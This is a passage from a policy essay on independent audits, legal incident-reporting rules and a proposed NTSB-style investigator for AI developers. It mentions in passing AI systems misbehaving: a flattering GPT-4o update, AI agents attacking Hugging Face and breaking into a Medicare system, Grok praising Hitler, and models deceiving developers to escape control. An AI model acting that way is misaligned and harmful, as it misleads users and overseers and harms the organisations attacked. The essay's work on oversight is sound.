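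If a developer's lawyers direct the inquiry after an incident, the exception for privileged information could entitle the company to remove the most damaging evidence. The parties could limit this risk by agreeing that transcripts, logs and test results do not become privileged just because a lawyer has asked for them.

The listed categories also do not obviously cover METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research. Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from that report so that rivals would not see it. METR began the project in August, so older terms may have applied. If the new terms allow the same removals, the right to publish without approval is weaker than it first appears.

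OpenAI's terms with Apollo Research give OpenAI more control over what is published. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo plans two reports and can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, a right it calls "meta-transparency" and considers essential to the pilot.

Under the strictest rule, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning before a launch. If there is no written record of the warning and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to give formal confirmation and how this limits the findings.

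A rule that keeps uncorroborated testimony out of the report has good reasons behind it, because employees can be mistaken and a company should be able to correct false claims about its systems. But it goes well beyond what Brundage and colleagues propose, which is to let a company correct factual errors without giving it undue influence over the conclusions. Staff may know facts that the records don't show, such as the missed warnings before the Hugging Face attack, and the rule could keep those facts out of the report.

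Apollo's right to report a refusal reduces the damage. In economic models of disclosure, silence protects a company mainly when outsiders cannot tell whether it has anything to hide. Readers of a published refusal learn that the company was asked to confirm something and chose not to. They still won't know whether the refusal concerned a trivial detail or a serious fault, so Apollo should describe the subject as specifically as its agreement allows.

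| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the reviewer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Broadly that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Material relevant to four claims |
| What the developer can redact | Limited categories, such as customer data and privileged information | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
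| What the reviewer can say about redactions | Their nature, and whether they were justified | How they affect the conclusions |
| Conversations with staff | Staff encouraged to share information as with colleagues | Publishable only if OpenAI confirms them or other evidence does |

### Levels of assurance

Independent reviews can justify very different degrees of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make these differences explicit. The levels depend on how much the auditor sees, how much the auditor has to trust the company, and whether the audit covers one system or the whole organisation.

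At the first level, which Brundage and colleagues consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly reach conclusions about a particular system. At the second, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and examine the whole company. At the third, they leave still fewer of the company's claims unchecked. At the fourth, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They think the two highest levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

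If a developer reports finding 12 cases of a fault in its transcripts during a self-audit, a first-level auditor who received those transcripts could confirm that the cases were real and accurately described. A second-level auditor, with access to the search tools, the staff and the records of other products, could judge whether the search was good enough to support the number. Only a fourth-level auditor could say that the company had not hidden other cases.

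The August investigation of the Hugging Face attack was probably close to the first level of this standard. METR's new access at Anthropic should allow a review closer to the second level, if six people can cover enough of the company. Nobody can yet rule out deliberate deception by a developer, and doing so is especially hard for a reviewer who uses the developer's own computers.

An audit can also go out of date within days if a developer changes the model, its instructions or the surrounding software. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state the assumptions it depends on, so that its conclusions lapse when those assumptions no longer hold. They propose combining periodic reviews with automated monitoring and new reviews after a major release or serious incident. For example, an audit of GPT‑4o completed a week before OpenAI's April 2025 update would have described a noticeably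 different model.

The proposal would also let auditors choose their own measures and widen the scope when they find something unexpected. OpenAI's agreement with the Hugging Face investigators, which fixed seven questions in advance, did not allow this.

Several of the proposal's 48 authors work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which carry out such reviews and would benefit from more demand for them. This is a reason to look harder at the claim that every leading developer needs an audit, and at who would check the auditors, though it is no objection to using the levels to describe an audit. The proposal does include an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This overseer is modelled on the US body that oversees the accountants of listed companies.

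### What an internal audit unit could add

An internal audit unit could do some of this work before outsiders arrive. In industries that have such units, the board approves their remit and budget, and product managers can't dismiss a unit's head or decide what it examines. At an AI developer, the unit would need engineers who can read transcripts and rerun models, and the right to see any record without asking the team that produced it.

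When a fault appears, outside auditors should first stop the normal deletion of records, then check the self-audit while the developer's engineers are still working on the cause. After OpenAI's security alert of 27 June, for example, auditors could have asked why on-call staff let the test continue, then re-examined a random sample of other alerts that staff had closed. If they checked 60 and found no mistakes, they could be 95 per cent confident that staff had mishandled fewer than about one in 20 of the closed alerts.

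An internal unit can also follow up on promises that outsiders cannot check. After the flattery episode, OpenAI promised to block launches over such faults, even if users liked the new version. Internal auditors could read the next year's launch decisions and tell the board how often anyone had raised the problem and what happened next. In May 2025, xAI promised to monitor Grok around the clock, and internal auditors could easily have tested that promise before the chatbot praised Hitler in July.

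The internal unit cannot replace outside review, mainly because its reports would normally stay inside the company. Its staff depend on the developer for pay, and many may own shares in it. The board that receives their reports may have pressed for a quick launch, or may read about a dangerous product and do nothing, as the groups in Armstrong's role-play did. Customers and victims would see none of this. An outside reviewer who could read the unit's reports and repeat a sample of its checks would learn much more from a short visit, and the unit's staff would have a reason to report candidly.

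### What the law requires after a fault

Contracts for outside review bind only the developers that sign them, but three sets of rules require the leading developers to report at least some incidents whether or not they have agreed to a review. Two are state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The third is the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers to report serious incidents. Following the EU's voluntary code of practice is a recognised way to meet that requirement.

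| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident", such as loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | A similar kind of safety incident | A serious incident, including a death, serious harm to health, or major disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
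| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in an emergency | A state office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Publication | Individual reports confidential, with anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 | Yearly reports by the state office | No general duty to publish individual reports |
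| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the reporting deadlines, because they exclude most of the faults that users notice. California's definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers loss of control and stolen or altered model weights (the numbers that training produces), if either causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape control is covered only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Neither OpenAI's flattering update nor Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs would have qualified.

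The European definition covers more of what happens in ordinary use. A chatbot's part in a suicide could count as a serious incident, although the developer may dispute that its model contributed, as OpenAI did in *Raine*. The Hugging Face attack is hard to classify under any of the definitions because nobody was hurt, it happened during a hacking test, and most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released. A lawyer could argue either way on whether it met California's definition, and the developer makes the first judgement.

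A reporting deadline generally starts only when the developer knows about an incident, so even a broad trigger would not have made OpenAI find the Medicare break-in sooner. If California's 15-day limit had applied from 12 August, by which time OpenAI had documented the break-in, the company would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. New York's 72-hour limit would have required a report by 15 August. But the report would have gone to an American state office, and none of the three sets of rules is mainly designed to warn the victim. A duty to notify affected organisations directly would have helped Australia more.

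The American penalties seem small compared with the cost of withdrawing a popular model. In Europe, a company with annual revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, hundreds of times the maximum for one violation in California. Higher fines could discourage companies from searching for faults, as they do in the economic models, so such fines should come with a reduction for prompt self-reporting and a duty to keep searching.

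Employees can reveal faults that their company does not disclose, and California's SB 53 protects those who assess safety risks and report a substantial danger. It also requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reports. This should make it harder for a company to keep a serious finding within a small team. The protection is aimed at catastrophic risks, however, so it may not cover an engineer worried about a chatbot's effect on distressed users.

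The European code comes closest to requiring outside review of released models. Developers that sign it agree, with exceptions, to use independent evaluators before release and to give a sufficient number of them free access afterwards to help monitor the model. One exception is for models comparable to one already shown to be safe. It could exempt small updates, and OpenAI had expected the version of GPT‑4o that flattered users to be a small update.

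Illinois SB 315 instead calls for annual audits. An annual audit can check whether a company kept its promises over the year, including those it made after a fault. It is less useful for explaining the fault itself, because the next audit could be eleven months away and the relevant transcripts might be gone by then. The auditor would need a list of the year's incidents, with the records preserved for each.

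Anyone can claim to be qualified to audit an AI company. California's planned registry of auditors could address this by setting minimum standards and disclosing conflicts of interest, but it would not by itself stop a developer from choosing the most lenient auditor on it.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies pledged, among other things, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

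The accord has had some effect. Both Anthropic and OpenAI cited it when they announced their new reviewers, and OpenAI described its four agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord. But thezvi pointed out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September. He thought the pilot plausibly satisfied the accord but fell short of the pledge. A loosely worded promise shared by six companies can therefore be easier for each company to meet than its own.

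### An investigator with the power to compel

Critics of the August investigation wanted a public body that could investigate without a developer's consent. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* describes a September 2026 Guardian article in which Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed one, modeled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. As far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident had done so with OpenAI's consent, and no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to do it instead.

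The new body could demand documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in outside experts such as METR. It could also require developers to preserve their records, as airlines must preserve wreckage. This may be its most valuable power when a released model has a fault, because a preservation order issued on the day of a report would stop a 30-day deletion rule from destroying the evidence, even if investigators needed months to assemble a team.

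An investigation is also different from a lawsuit. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court can force OpenAI to hand over documents, but the state has to prove a case and the company has to defend itself, so neither is trying to give a complete account of the cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finds the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it can't fine anyone.

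One of developers' objections to giving outsiders this power is that investigators would learn trade secrets. Arnold and Llerena would protect some confidential information by statute, and Brundage and colleagues note that companies already share sensitive material with financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. METR (2026) describes how it limits exposure by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename. The need to protect trade secrets is a good reason for rules like these, but a weak reason to refuse an investigation altogether.

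Security is a more serious concern, because a body that held secrets from several developers would be a very attractive target. METR, one of the outside reviewers, disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for using public models and had later probed its public systems. It believed they had reached no sensitive information in either incident. Keeping the evidence on the developer's premises avoids most of this risk, and OpenAI's programme uses a secure on-site environment. The drawback is that the developer controls the machines investigators work on and might be able to see what they look for. Keeping the most important records at a neutral site with no internet connection would be slower but fairer.

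The shortage of experts is probably the hardest objection to answer. According to a statement in Haggstrom's *The situation we are in*, METR and other independent groups feel "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development and struggle even to read and respond to developers' safety claims. Money can solve part of this. In November, METR (2025) estimated that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in the following year, and it has since raised far more. Teaching people to trace a fault through a model's training takes longer, and developers can usually pay them more than a government can. A new agency might recruit from METR, which would not increase the number of investigators in the country.

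Arnold and Llerena's plan to let the agency work with outside experts would ease the problem. The NTSB also lets a manufacturer's engineers take part in an investigation, while the board's own staff lead it and write the conclusions. Applied to AI, this would let investigators use the developer's knowledge without giving the developer control over the scope or the report. The manufacturer could still steer investigators towards a convenient explanation, so they would need enough expertise of their own to notice.

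Compelling developers to cooperate might also make their employees less candid. OpenAI's researchers spoke in some depth with the investigators in August, and they might have said much less to an official with their lawyers beside them. American law addresses part of this problem for transport accidents by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Investigators of AI faults would need a similar rule, so that employees could speak to them without the resulting report being used in a lawsuit against their employer. Victims could still use the underlying facts in court. Compulsion could hardly make matters worse at developers that would never invite investigators in.

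One safeguard in the proposal may restrict investigators too much. To reassure developers that an inquiry would not become a general search of their files, Arnold and Llerena would allow investigations only after clear triggers and limit them to the incident. OpenAI's agreement with the August investigators had a similar limit, which kept them from asking whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern. Unless the law treats a search for similar incidents as part of investigating the first one, even an investigator with a subpoena could miss another incident like the Medicare break-in.
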